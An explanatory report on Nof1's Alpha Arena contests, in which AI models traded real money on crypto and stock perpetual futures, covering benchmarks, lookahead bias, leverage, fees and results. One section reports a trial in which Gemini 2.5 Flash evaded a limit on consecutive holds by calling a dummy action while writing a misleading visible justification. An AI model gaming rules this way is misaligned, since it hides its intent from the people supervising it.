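# Grok 4.20's win in the Alpha Arena stock trading contest

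## Why AI models are tested by trading real money

Grok 4.20, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, won Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, a public competition in which AI models trade real money without human help. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, and the official season ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Grok entered as an unnamed "mystery model". Its return averaged 12.11% across the four contests, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and only six of the 32 accounts made money. Most people heard of the win in mid-January 2026, from posts on X and news reports such as Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* (2026). The timing and wording of that coverage were misleading, because the season had ended six weeks earlier and the models had traded contracts that follow the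 price of a stock or stock index, not shares.

### Nof1's case against fixed tests

Alpha Arena belongs to Nof1, a research company founded by Jay Azhang, a computer engineer from New York. In the contest's first season, in October and November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency and four lost money. When the second season opened, ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) quoted a post in which Azhang explained the contest's purpose: "Most AI benchmarks test knowledge, our goal is to test judgement".

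Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* begins with a flaw in the usual way of ranking AI models. A benchmark is normally a fixed set of questions with known answers. Once it is public, the questions and answers spread across the web, developers gather web text to train their next models, and those models are then tested on questions whose answers were in their training data. Nof1 believes many models already owe high scores to direct memorisation. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* cites research in which slight changes to the questions altered the scores radically, as one would expect if the models relied heavily on memory.

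Next week's prices cannot be in a model's training data because they do not exist yet. Trading also changes prices, so a method that worked last month may stop working once others adopt it. Nof1 calls markets "the ultimate test of intelligence" on its website, according to Blockworks' *AI trades on Hyperliquid*.

The unpredictability of markets also makes them a poor test of AI models. A correct exam answer always earns its mark, but a sensible trade can lose money and a foolish one can make it. A score in dollars therefore reflects both judgement and chance, and over two weeks the share of chance may be very large. Before its first season had finished, Nof1 said it did not expect any model to do well and warned that early successes "may be the result of luck".

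Testing a model in a simulated account would cost nothing, but Nof1 says that such "paper trading", though a useful baseline, leaves out the difficulties of dealing with actual counterparties. A simulation usually assumes that an order goes through at the price on the screen. In a real market, somebody has to take the other side of the trade and may have information that the model lacks, a problem that traders call adverse selection. Real trades also incur fees. Nof1 also wanted outsiders to be able to check the trades, and the cryptocurrency exchange it chose, Hyperliquid, makes each account's trades public.

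Nof1 also has a commercial interest in these contests. According to a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, the firm's business is a system that lets ordinary investors build AI agents to trade their own strategies, and many such competitions help launch other products. SUI Group, a listed company that co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1 that month, presented the models' heavy losses as support for the firm's thesis that today's models need purpose-built training before they can trade well. A competition in which most entrants lose money therefore suits the company's pitch. This is some reason for caution about what Nof1 and its investors say the trades prove, though not a reason to doubt the trades themselves.

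### Lookahead bias

A cheaper and much older way to judge a trading strategy is to run it on past prices and see what it would have earned. This is called a backtest, and it can cover twenty years of prices in an afternoon. It works reasonably well for a simple rule, such as "buy when the price is above its average of the last 50 days", because the rule contains no record of what happened next.

A language model does contain such a record. The Bloomberg report gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The tester may supply only the prices and headlines of early March, but the model was trained on years of later writing about the pandemic, the crash and the recovery. Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove that knowledge. The model can still choose to sell before the fall and buy near the bottom, so its profit does not show how it would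 have performed at the time.

This error, called lookahead bias, credits a trader with foresight when the trader already had the outcome. It is older than language models. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, lists ordinary ways it occurs, such as using a "centred" moving average, which includes prices from after a given day in that day's value. With language models, the leaked information is in the model itself, where it is harder to find. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both a piece of company news and later articles on how the share price reacted, so a model learns to associate the two. The paper tests for this by giving a model only a company and a date and asking which way the outcome went, because a model with no news to analyse can do well only by remembering.

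*DatedGPT* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this bias by comparing models whose training text stops before the test period with versions whose training text runs past it. It uses both to score sentiment and build share portfolios. The later text raised the average portfolio return by about a sixth for the paper's own instruction-following model and by nearly two thirds for another family of models, but a third family showed no such pattern.

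*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) looks for the same thing by comparing two periods. It first computes a model's alpha, a term for the return that a trader adds beyond some passive alternative. Here the alternative is to buy at the start and hold:

alpha = return of the model − return of buy-and-hold

It then subtracts the alpha of the earlier period from that of the later one. If a model beats buy-and-hold by 15 percentage points in years that its training data cover and by 2 points afterwards, the difference is −13, and the earlier success was probably in part recall. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

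Nof1 is right that live trading prevents models from relying on memorised prices. Grok 4.20 cannot have memorised the prices of late November 2025, because nobody had them when the season began. But models can also be tested on past markets, so the Bloomberg report's conclusion that they have to be assessed in live ones is too strong. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replays past markets to the models with names both visible and hidden, releases each headline only after the minute it was published, and checks every run for leaks. These precautions take a lot of work, but they allow many runs over the same days.

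*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) lists Alpha Arena among the tests meant to remove lookahead bias, but objects that their results can't be replicated because they are tied to one period. Language models also produce different output from run to run, so the same model with the same instructions might have had a different result over the same two weeks. In Wang's backtests, two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the model's random choices, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

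### Contracts, leverage and fees

A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. A $1,000 short earns $30 if the price drops by 3% and loses $30 if it rises by 3%. In Alpha Arena, the models could go long or short on each contract.

The contracts were perpetual futures, or "perps". Unlike ordinary futures, which settle on an expiry date, a perpetual can be held for as long as there is enough money behind it. Bloomberg Law's *Stocks Go 24-7 in New Crypto Betting Markets With 100x Leverage* (2025) describes it as a way to take a long or short position on a price without owning the asset. Small regular payments between the long and short sides, known as funding, keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Perpetuals developed in cryptocurrency markets, and in the autumn of 2025 developers were only beginning to offer them on American stocks.

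Season 1.5 used contracts from one such developer, trade.xyz, which runs its markets on Hyperliquid. Going long on the Nvidia contract was a bet on Nvidia's share price and gave the trader no share or vote. Another contract, XYZ100, followed the Nasdaq-100 index of large companies. The market was new and small. The Defiant's *Tokenized Equity Market on Hyperliquid Heats Up*, written just after the Nvidia and Tesla contracts opened, put their combined trading at $26 million in 24 hours. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, tends to be wider in a small market, and traders pay it on top of any fee.

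Perpetuals also make it easy to trade with leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. At 10 times leverage, a $10,000 account controls a $100,000 position. If the price falls by 1%, a long position loses $1,000, or 10% of the account. A 10% fall would lose the whole $10,000, but the exchange liquidates the position a little before that, forcing it closed while some of the trader's money is still there to cover the loss. The models used close to 10 times leverage. *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper by Lu that draws on the trade records, gives an average of 9.1 for Grok 4.20 in New Baseline, the contest with the fewest special rules.

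In the first season, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 went long on 0.62 bitcoin on 19 October 2025 at a price of about $108,000. The position was worth roughly $67,000, but with 20 times leverage it required only about $3,350 from Claude's account. A 5% fall in the price would have wiped out that money, and the liquidation price in Nof1's log was closer still, at $103,972, or 3.8% below the purchase price. Claude had also set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss, an order to get out if the price fell to $106,361. Bitcoin reached the target after almost 16 hours. The price had risen by less than 3%, but the trade earned $1,807, about 18% of what the account had held beforehand.

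Nof1 says it allows leverage because Hyperliquid's users trade that way, because it brings results sooner, and because it stress-tests how a model handles risk. But leverage magnifies the results of lucky guesses as much as those of good judgement, so the faster results are not better evidence of skill, a drawback Nof1 does not discuss.

Fees do their damage more quietly. Suppose that the exchange charges 0.05% of the position for every order, an illustrative rate. On a position of $100,000 that is $50 to buy and another $50 to sell. One purchase and sale thus costs $100, or 1% of a $10,000 account, and 100 of them cost $10,000, which is the whole account, even if the price never moves. (A trader who cut the position as the account shrank, so as to stay at 10 times leverage, would still lose about 63%.) More generally, with leverage L, a favourable price move r, a fee rate f and n orders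 of the same size:

return on the account ≈ L × (r − n × f)

At this rate, a trader who buys and sells once makes a profit only if the price moves more than 0.1% in the right direction. Leverage does not change that threshold, because it multiplies the fee along with the gain.

Nof1 ran into this problem while preparing the first season. The models traded too often and took gains so small that fees wiped them out, so costs dominated the overall result. The company rewrote its instructions to ask for a definite exit plan and for fewer, larger positions, and it also lists the introduction of leverage among the remedies. By the formula above, placing fewer orders, each aimed at a bigger price move, would have helped, but leverage cannot have.

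The last term is the Sharpe ratio, which sets a return against the risk that went into it. It is the average excess return, meaning the return above what a safe investment would have paid, divided by the variability of that excess return:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess return

An account that gains 0.1% a day on average, with daily results that typically differ from that average by 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Analysts usually annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252, which gives roughly 1.6. An account with the same average gain but daily swings of 5% would have a ratio a fifth as high. Before fees, leverage doesn't change the ratio, because doubling every position doubles both the average gain and the swings. To discourage reckless bets, Nof1 showed the first season's models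 their own Sharpe ratio each time it asked them for a decision, but the only goal it set them was profit.

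## October and November 2025: the first season, in cryptocurrency

Alpha Arena's first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six AI models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on bitcoin, ether, Solana, BNB, XRP and Dogecoin. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Only Qwen and DeepSeek made money. Grok 4, an earlier model than the one that won the stock season, lost about half its account.

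### What the models saw and could do

A language model takes in text and produces text, so to trade it needs a harness, which is the software and prompts that feed it data and turn its answers into orders. Every two to three minutes, Nof1's harness sent each model a system prompt with standing instructions on fees, position sizes and answer format, and a user prompt with fresh market data and the state of the model's account. Nof1 showed the user prompts on its website but did not include the system prompt when it described the season, so outsiders could not tell how much the instructions influenced the models' trading.

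For each coin the user prompt contained the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, some longer-term figures at four-hour intervals, trading volume, the funding rate and the number of open contracts. It also contained several technical indicators, which are formulas that traders apply to past prices. An exponential moving average, or EMA, gives recent prices more weight than old ones. The MACD subtracts a slow moving average from a fast one, so it is positive when the price has been rising lately. The relative strength index, or RSI, compares gains with losses over a chosen number of intervals:

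RSI = 100 × average gain ÷ (average gain + average loss)

A figure of 50 means that rises and falls have balanced. Traders often read a figure above 70 as a sign that the price has risen too fast, and one below 30 as a sign that it has fallen too fast. Anyone on the exchange can compute these numbers, so they gave the models no advantage over other traders.

A model had four possible actions: buy to open a long position, sell to open a short one, hold, or close. It could not enlarge or reduce an open position. For each new position it chose the quantity and the leverage, which Nof1 capped at 20x, according to Sina. It also had to supply a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan with a profit target, a stop-loss and an "invalidation condition", an event that would void the reason for the trade. Nof1 added these fields while testing prompts. It says they improved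 performance but gives no figures.

The models had no news, no web search, no tools for running code and no record of earlier calls. The account data they received included open positions and their exit plans, but not the reasoning behind those plans. All six models received the same prompts and data. Nof1 used the highest available reasoning setting for every model except Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner.

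Azhang said afterwards that he had made the task hard on purpose. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* quotes him as saying that language models handle long series of numbers poorly, "but that's all the context we gave them". The heavy losses are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would trade if they had news and company reports to read.

### Claude's bitcoin trade

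Nof1 published the prompts, reasoning and output together for only one trade, the bitcoin position that Claude opened on 19 October. By then Claude had been trading for 40 hours. Its account was worth $10,259, including $8,309 in free cash, and it already held a long position in XRP worth about $12,400.

Claude first checked the XRP position against its exit plan, which was to close the position if bitcoin fell below $105,000. Bitcoin was at $107,982. Claude then reviewed the other coins and chose bitcoin, committing 40% of its cash. It set the stop-loss 1.5% below the current price, so at 20 times leverage it would lose 30% of the stake, or $997, if the price hit the stop. Claude put its confidence at 0.72 and planned to abandon the trade if the four-hour RSI, then at 45, fell back below 40.

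The harness sent the order to Hyperliquid, which filled it at $108,026 per bitcoin. Claude's bitcoin and XRP positions were now together worth nearly eight times as much as its account.

The data supported the trade less than Claude's summary suggested. Claude wrote that bitcoin was "breaking above consolidation", or rising out of a narrow price range, but the price was lower than it had been twelve minutes earlier. Bitcoin was also 2.3% below its 50-period average on the four-hour figures. The prompt listed current volume as 5.5 and average volume as 5,047, so either trading had almost stopped or the current figure was faulty or incomplete. Claude's reasoning does not mention the 50-period average or the volume.

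For the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness sent new data about every two minutes, and Claude kept the position all 443 times. At the last of these calls, bitcoin was $142.50 short of the $111,000 target. Claude noted this and left its existing exit order in place, which automatically closed the position when the price reached the target.

At exactly $111,000, the gain would have been about $1,844 before costs. Blockworks puts the actual purchase at $66,978 and the sale at $68,844, a difference of $1,866, but reports a profit of $1,807. The other $59, about 0.04% of the two orders' combined value, presumably went on fees and funding.

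Claude did not need memory to make its 443 consistent decisions, because every prompt repeated its exit plan. This reminder does not fully explain the consistency, since Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same kind of reminder in trial runs before the launch and more often closed positions early, against its own plan.

A trade of this shape does not have to succeed most of the time. Claude stood to lose about $1,030 at its stop-loss and to gain about $1,840 at its target, and the share of such trades that must succeed for a trader to break even is

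break-even rate = loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 1,030 ÷ 2,870 ≈ 36%

before fees. Protos puts the share of winning trades over the whole season at between 25% and 30% for all six models. Their other trades had other ratios of gain to loss, but a trader who always used Claude's ratio would have lost money at that rate. Claude's account stood at almost $12,300 just before the bitcoin trade closed, and it ended the season well below $10,000.

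### Misread prompts and an evaded rule

While preparing the season, Nof1 found that small details of a prompt could disrupt the models' trading. Its early prompts listed market data with the newest figures first. Although the prompts stated this order, several models read the lists as oldest first. Such a model would read a coin's rise from $95 to $100 as a fall from $100 to $95, and would short the coin if it was following the trend. Nof1 fixed the problem by reversing the lists, but the season's prompts still stated the order in capital letters above the data.

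Inconsistent wording also caused problems. Nof1 had used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and the models sometimes guessed the correct meaning and sometimes hesitated. Defining the terms fixed this. Nof1 acknowledges that the wording was ambiguous, but argues that a reliable trading agent should choose a sensible interpretation and continue.

Some models also had trouble following their own plans. GPT-5 was unsure how to apply its own phrase "EMA20 reclaim", which presumably meant the price rising back above its 20-period average. A smaller Qwen model entered a position at $4,463.70 and planned to take its profit after a 0.5% rise, which it miscalculated as $4,477.47 instead of about $4,486. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated, and held the position instead of taking the profit. Nof1 accepts that the harness may have partly caused these mistakes, and a model that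 cannot see the reasoning behind its plan is likely to make them.

In one trial, Nof1 tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the Gemini model in the contest. It gave the model a record of its past actions and allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. It also added a one-line field for the model's thinking and an extra action, `set_trading_plan`. When the model reached the limit, its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then used `set_trading_plan`, wrote a neutral line in the thinking field to justify a change of plan, and immediately resumed holding. The extra action meant the holds were no longer consecutive, so the model complied with the limit while evading its purpose.

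Nof1 calls this "rule-gaming" and "deception". "Rule-gaming" is fair, but the offence is slight, because holding is often the right decision and Nof1 had left an obvious way round the limit. The charge of deception, which concerns the gap between the model's internal reasoning and what it wrote in the visible field, is more serious. A supervisor who read only that field would have seen an ordinary change of plan and not learned that the model was getting round a restriction. Nof1 describes one such episode and does not say how often the behaviour occurred.

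### Final balances

Sources give two different sets of final figures. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) attributes its list to Azhang, but adds that the contest's own website showed worse results. The gains and losses in Protos imply different balances for four of the six models. Sina's percentages match those in Protos, as does the 62.66% loss for GPT-5 in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025), which relays the South China Morning Post's reporting. The Protos figures are therefore probably correct. The choice matters most for Grok 4, which lost 45% on one list and 58% on the other.

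The table sets both lists beside two earlier standings, one from Blockworks and one from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*.

| Model | After 2½ days (Blockworks) | 31 October (Datawallet) | Final (Protos) | Final (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $10,716 | $13,121 | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $13,553 | $14,764 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,347 | $8,835 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
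| Grok 4 | $13,085 | $6,119 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,708 | $3,307 | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $7,189 | $2,473 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

On the Protos figures, the six accounts together shrank from $60,000 to about $43,200, a loss of 28%.

The rankings changed a lot during the season. After two and a half days, Grok 4 was second, with a gain of 31%. Around 22 October the market turned, and most of the accounts fell into loss. By 27 October the market had recovered, and Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. DeepSeek then lost about half its balance within a week. It was still $1,643 ahead of Qwen on 31 October, three days before the season ended, but it finished $1,743 behind Qwen, the winner. Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end".

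Later results cast doubt on explanations written during the season. Datawallet attributed DeepSeek's lead on 31 October to steady long positions and consistent exits, and praised its "surgical precision" in managing risk. The account lost 29% over the next three days. DeepSeek may well have traded the same way throughout and lost money because the market fell.

Much of the press treated the result as a match between China and the United States, as in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Malik took it as support for the view that Chinese AI systems are beginning to rival Western ones, but noted that Alibaba owns the newspaper that reported the story. If chance alone had decided the six places, the two Chinese models would have had a 1 in 15 chance of taking the first two. That is not very rare, especially for a pattern that people picked out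 after seeing the result.

Two and a half days into the season, Blockworks also compared the models with buying and holding bitcoin. Bitcoin had gained 3.5%, and four of the models had gained more. Sina points out that the final results came without such a comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the models' returns came from their trading and how much from the market.

### How the models differed

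With a call every two to three minutes, each model made roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions over the season, very few of which led to a trade. Protos counted 238 trades by Gemini and 38 by Claude, and Sina reported 43 by Qwen.

Trading frequency explains only part of the results. Gemini's frequent trading cost it $1,331 in fees, but that was less than a quarter of its $5,671 loss. Much of the rest came from losing trades. In the first days, for example, it shorted 0.3 bitcoin at $106,646 and closed the position a day and a half later at $109,049, losing $750. Claude made fewer trades than Qwen but still lost 31%.

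Position sizes varied even more than the number of trades. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, more than Gemini, on less than a fifth as many trades. If both paid the same rate as Claude did on its bitcoin trade, Qwen's average position was about $44,000 and Gemini's was roughly $6,400. This is consistent with the one position Blockworks saw in Qwen's account on the third day, a $42,720 long position in ether with 20 times leverage. Qwen made 43 trades with a success rate of 25% to 30%, so it owed its first place to about a dozen winning trades.

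Some of this boldness may have come from the prompt. Nof1 had told the models to size their positions by their own confidence, and Qwen routinely reported more confidence than the others. According to Datawallet, its average was 0.83 by 31 October, against 0.63 for GPT-5. Nof1 saw no relation between these scores and trading results. Under that instruction, a model that habitually reports high confidence will place bigger bets whether or not its judgement is better. Sina makes the broader point that the season could not separate the models' own inclinations from the effects of the risk rules in the prompt.

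Nof1 also reports differences between the models' trading styles, mostly from its trial runs. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini went short much more often than the rest, and Claude almost never did. Grok 4 held its positions longest and typically traded least. Grok 4 and DeepSeek set their profit targets and stop-losses furthest from the entry price, and Qwen set them closest. Claude and Qwen usually had only one or two positions open, while some other models held most or all of the six coins at once.

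Not all of these habits were clear in the season's trading. Grok 4 reportedly shorted more often than most of the models, but Bitcoin Magazine found that it had been long on Dogecoin, with 10 times leverage, for most of the contest up to that point, and Datawallet also describes it as mainly long. Gemini fitted its description better and at one stage was short on all six coins.

### Comparison with random trading

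Late in October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, Magnus Ross began a blog post to show that such a gain required no skill. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) describes a program that replayed past prices of the same six coins and traded them at random, with leverage and a trading frequency similar to the models'. Lookahead bias cannot affect this test because random trades don't depend on any information. In about 10% of cases, the random trader did as well as the best model. Researchers usually require a figure below 5% to call a result statistically significant, so even the best account's peak gain did not meet that threshold.

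The models' case is weaker still, because Ross set the best of six accounts against one random trader at a time. Suppose that six traders act at random and independently, each with a 10% chance of doing that well. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

so a gain of this size somewhere among six accounts would be quite ordinary. The real accounts were not independent, since after the first weekend all six were long on much the same coins. Shared bets make it less likely that anyone at all succeeds, but more likely that two accounts soar together, as Qwen's and DeepSeek's did.

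The market then fell, which Ross admits with some regret made his calculation almost unnecessary. He compared the final results with the spread of outcomes from random trading and concluded that no model had done better than random, and that nobody should trust any of them with their savings. Nof1 had reported that the models had distinct trading styles, but Ross thought these might only reflect each model's bias towards producing certain words. He suspected that the task was much too hard for models of this kind, but acknowledged that the set-up might have held them back and wanted to see a version with news and social media posts.

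A result that looks random does not prove that the trader has no skill, because over 17 days even a skilled trader's results are mostly noise. The average gain adds up in proportion to the number of days n, while the chance swings grow only with its square root, so that

expected gain ÷ typical chance swing = daily Sharpe ratio × √n

A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1 would be a good record for a professional fund, but over a 17-day season it gives a t-statistic of 0.1 × √17, or about 0.4. The usual threshold for telling skill from chance is about 2, which would take 400 days to reach at that ratio. Nof1 had argued that when a model decides every few minutes or hours, "good reasoning tends to show up in results". This was too optimistic for such a short season, in which some accounts made only a few dozen trades.

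Elsewhere in the same post, Nof1 was more careful. It denied that a single run could establish a lasting "best" trading model, and it listed prompt bias, small samples and the short period as flaws of the season. It had also seen the models' ranking and the correlations between the models change from one trial run to the next. Rankings also shifted in a later test with simulated money. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed five models for about 30 days under several set-ups and found that pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 19 to 29 times in each set-up.

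Nof1 trusted the models' behaviour more than their profits, and said that the patterns had been consistent across its trials. This is reasonable in principle, because a season produces thousands of decisions but only one final balance per model. However, Nof1 published no counts from the trial runs, and a habit that appears under one prompt may disappear under another. Azhang said that the next season would test several prompts in parallel, and Season 1.5 did so with its four contests.

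## November 2025: the rules and entrants of the stock contest

In Season 1.5, the models traded contracts on American technology stocks instead of cryptocurrencies and were given more to read. Nof1 gave each of the eight models $10,000 in each of the four contests, for a total of $320,000.

Lu's student paper, which quotes Nof1's website, gives the most detailed account of the rules. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, by Lu and Wang, is a Grade 10 school project that presents the same research. Some of the research's interpretations of individual trades are doubtful, but its dates and descriptions of the contests mostly agree with other sources.

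### News, memory and a new prompt

For Season 1.5, Nof1 rewrote the prompt and the harness. It also supplemented the market figures with news, measures of market sentiment, company fundamentals such as sales and profits, and index order books, which list the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price.

The models also had memory and a capacity for "reflexive self-improvement", according to ForkLog. This probably means the harness recorded each model's decisions and later showed them to the model so it could correct its mistakes. The first season's models had no such record.

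Sina reports that every Alpha Arena entrant received equal capital, the same data and the same prompts. The hosts of the podcast Limitless wondered whether Grok 4.20 had better information because xAI has access to posts on X. If all eight models received the same data, Grok had no private news feed during the season, though its training may have included more posts from X than its rivals' did.

Outsiders could also see more than before: according to Sina, Nof1 archived the prompts, reasoning and orders of Season 1.5 for anyone to read.

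The market, the data and the prompt all changed between seasons, so comparing the seasons cannot isolate the effect of any one change. The Limitless hosts attributed GPT-5.1's better result to OpenAI's improvements since GPT-5, but GPT-5.1 also had news to read and different assets to trade.

### The four contests

New Baseline was the general case, with the new data and memory and no special restrictions. The models still borrowed heavily. Average leverage ranged from 8.1 to 9.4 among the seven of eight models for which Lu gives figures (all but Grok 4).

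For Monk Mode, Nof1 changed the instructions to stress "capital preservation, survival, and stronger risk management practices". The prompt set thresholds for risk and for trading and, in Lu's account, encouraged "doing nothing". Sina adds that strict stop-losses were compulsory. Most of the models traded less than in New Baseline. Six of the seven that Lu covers paid lower fees, while DeepSeek paid 47% more. Together, the seven paid about $6,590 instead of $10,550. Average leverage was only slightly lower, at 8.1 compared with 8.8, so most of the saving must have come from fewer or smaller trades.

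In Situational Awareness, each model could see its rivals' account values and its own rank. Lu writes that the goal in this contest was to become number one rather than to promote long-term growth. This is Lu's paraphrase, not Nof1's wording. ForkLog and Sina mention only the ranking data. The prompt may well have told the models to aim for first place, but the evidence does not establish this. The Limitless hosts also describe Grok studying its rivals' individual trades, which neither ForkLog nor Sina supports.

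The exact goal matters because a trader who wants to finish first should sometimes take bets that a trader who wants to make money would refuse. Suppose the leader is up 10% with a day to go, and a rival has made nothing. The rival can take a safe gain of 2%, or a bet with even odds of gaining or losing 15%. The bet earns nothing on average, but it is the rival's only chance of winning. The leader may do best to stop trading.

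Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade, and ForkLog confirms that it was compulsory. Lu gives the most specific levels, 20 times on the Nasdaq contract and 10 times on single stocks. Sina reports that Nof1 lifted the limits on leverage, and the Limitless hosts guess at 20 to 50 times before settling on about 30. Lu's figures may have been the highest levels that the market allowed at the time. By 2026 the maximum for the Nasdaq contract was 30 times, according to Datawallet's *TradeXYZ Explained*.

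A rule of this kind sets the leverage of a trade but not the amount of money behind it. If a model stakes a share s of its account at leverage L and the price moves by r in its favour, then before fees

return on the account ≈ s × L × r

At 20 times leverage, a model that staked its whole account would gain or lose 20% when the index moved by 1%. If it staked only a twentieth of its account, it would gain or lose 1%, the same as if it had invested the whole account without leverage. No minimum stake appears in any of the descriptions, so a cautious model could have offset the rule by staking less. The rule changed little for single stocks, because the models were already choosing leverage of 8 or 9 in New Baseline.

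The four contests were only loosely controlled, though Sina calls them a controlled experiment. Max Leverage comes closest to changing one thing at a time. Monk Mode changed several instructions at once, and Situational Awareness may have changed the goal as well as the information. Each model also had only one account per contest, and Wang's backtests suggest that two runs of the same model can differ by several percentage points by chance alone. A gap of that size between a model's New Baseline and Monk Mode accounts would be weak evidence about the effect of the instructions.

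### What the models traded

The models traded perpetual futures on seven assets. Sina lists Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Palantir and the Nasdaq-100 index. Lu lists Apple instead of Amazon, but none of the trades printed in the paper involves either company.

Hyperliquid and trade.xyz ran the market together. Hyperliquid lets outside developers open their own perpetual markets on its exchange under a scheme called HIP-3, and trade.xyz was the first to do so. According to Blockworks Research's *Weekends are for trading*, Hyperliquid's software matches orders, collects funding payments and carries out liquidations, while trade.xyz supplies two prices. The oracle price estimates the underlying asset's value from outside markets. The exchange uses the mark price to value open positions and decide whether to liquidate them.

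The contracts settle in cash, according to trade.xyz's *Overview*, so a model's profit depended on the contract's price and not directly on the share price. Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet company that offers these contracts, warns that the two prices can differ, especially when the stock market is closed.

The regular session of the American stock market lasts six and a half hours, five days a week, but the contracts trade around the clock, including at weekends. For much of the night, trade.xyz can still use prices from other markets. Its Nasdaq-100 contract, XYZ100, follows quotes for index futures. Trade.xyz's *XYZ100 and Index Perpetuals* states that these quotes are available for nearly 23 hours a day, five days a week. At the weekend they stop too, and the price depends mainly on trading on Hyperliquid.

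This exposed the models to risks that an ordinary shareholder does not face in the same form. In one message that the Limitless hosts read out, GPT-5.1 wrote that it was keeping its long positions in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft over a weekend. Someone who owns Nvidia shares outright can ignore a brief fall on a Sunday, but at 10 times leverage such a fall could liquidate the position before the stock market reopened. The venue restricts price moves when outside prices are unavailable. Datawallet gives the limit for XYZ100 as 3.5% in either direction by 2026, though the limit may have been different in November 2025. A long position with 20 times leverage would still lose 70% of the money behind it in a 3.5% fall.

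Trading was also thin by the standards of the stock market. Blockworks Research counted $5.16 million of trading in XYZ100 on Saturday 18 October, a month before the season, and $7.89 million the next day. That was enough for accounts of $10,000, but not always enough to fill an order in one piece. On 11 December, Grok 4.20's New Baseline account bought about $3,100 of XYZ100 in nine pieces within three seconds, all at $25,732 and some worth less than $40. Lu interprets these as small trades meant to "test the water". Because the price was identical, it is more likely that Grok placed a single order, which the exchange filled from several small offers. If so, Lu's trade counts, which reach about a thousand for some accounts over a few days, include each piece of an order and don't show how many trading decisions were made.

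Anyone who used Hyperliquid could take the other side of the eight models' trades. Lu is also wrong to assume that the models traded only with one another.

### The eight entrants

Four models returned from the first season unchanged, and OpenAI and Google each entered a newer version. The other two entrants were new to the competition. One was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ForkLog described the other only as a "secret LLM from a leading AI laboratory".

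| Entrant | Developer | First-season entrant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | none |
| Mystery model (Grok 4.20) | xAI | none |

xAI thus had two of the eight entrants, although the public knew of only one at the time.

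### When the money was at risk

Lu divides the trading into three periods: a trial from 12 to 20 November, the official season from 20 November to 3 December, and a further period until 12 December. Lu cites Nof1's website for the official dates. The rules were the same in all three periods.

Sources differ by a day on the launch date. Azhang announced on 19 November that the season was live, and the rules of a prediction market on the winner, which Struct reproduces, give the same date. Lu and Sina give 20 November, probably because they count from the first full day. The identification number of Azhang's post on X encodes its time, 4:24 p.m. in New York, which was shortly after the stock market had closed, so the first full day was 20 November.

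The accounts carried over their balances from a trial that began on 12 November, eight days before the official start. Lu's weekly figures start at $10,000 on that date. By 19 November, Grok 4.20 had $10,409 in New Baseline and $10,006 in Monk Mode, while DeepSeek had $10,291 and $10,661. No source mentions that Nof1 reset the balances to $10,000 for the launch. Lu gives weekly figures for only these two models, and not all eight can have started together, because Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until 18 November. That model probably missed most of the trial.

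The missing reset makes an early standing hard to interpret. ForkLog published its report at 9:16 a.m. in New York on 20 November, before the stock market's first opening since the launch. Gemini's Max Leverage account already stood at $11,743, and DeepSeek's had lost more than $1,000. Gemini could have made its gain overnight. If it had staked the whole account, a rise of 0.9% in the Nasdaq contract or 1.7% in a single stock would have been enough. But part of the gain may have dated from the trial.

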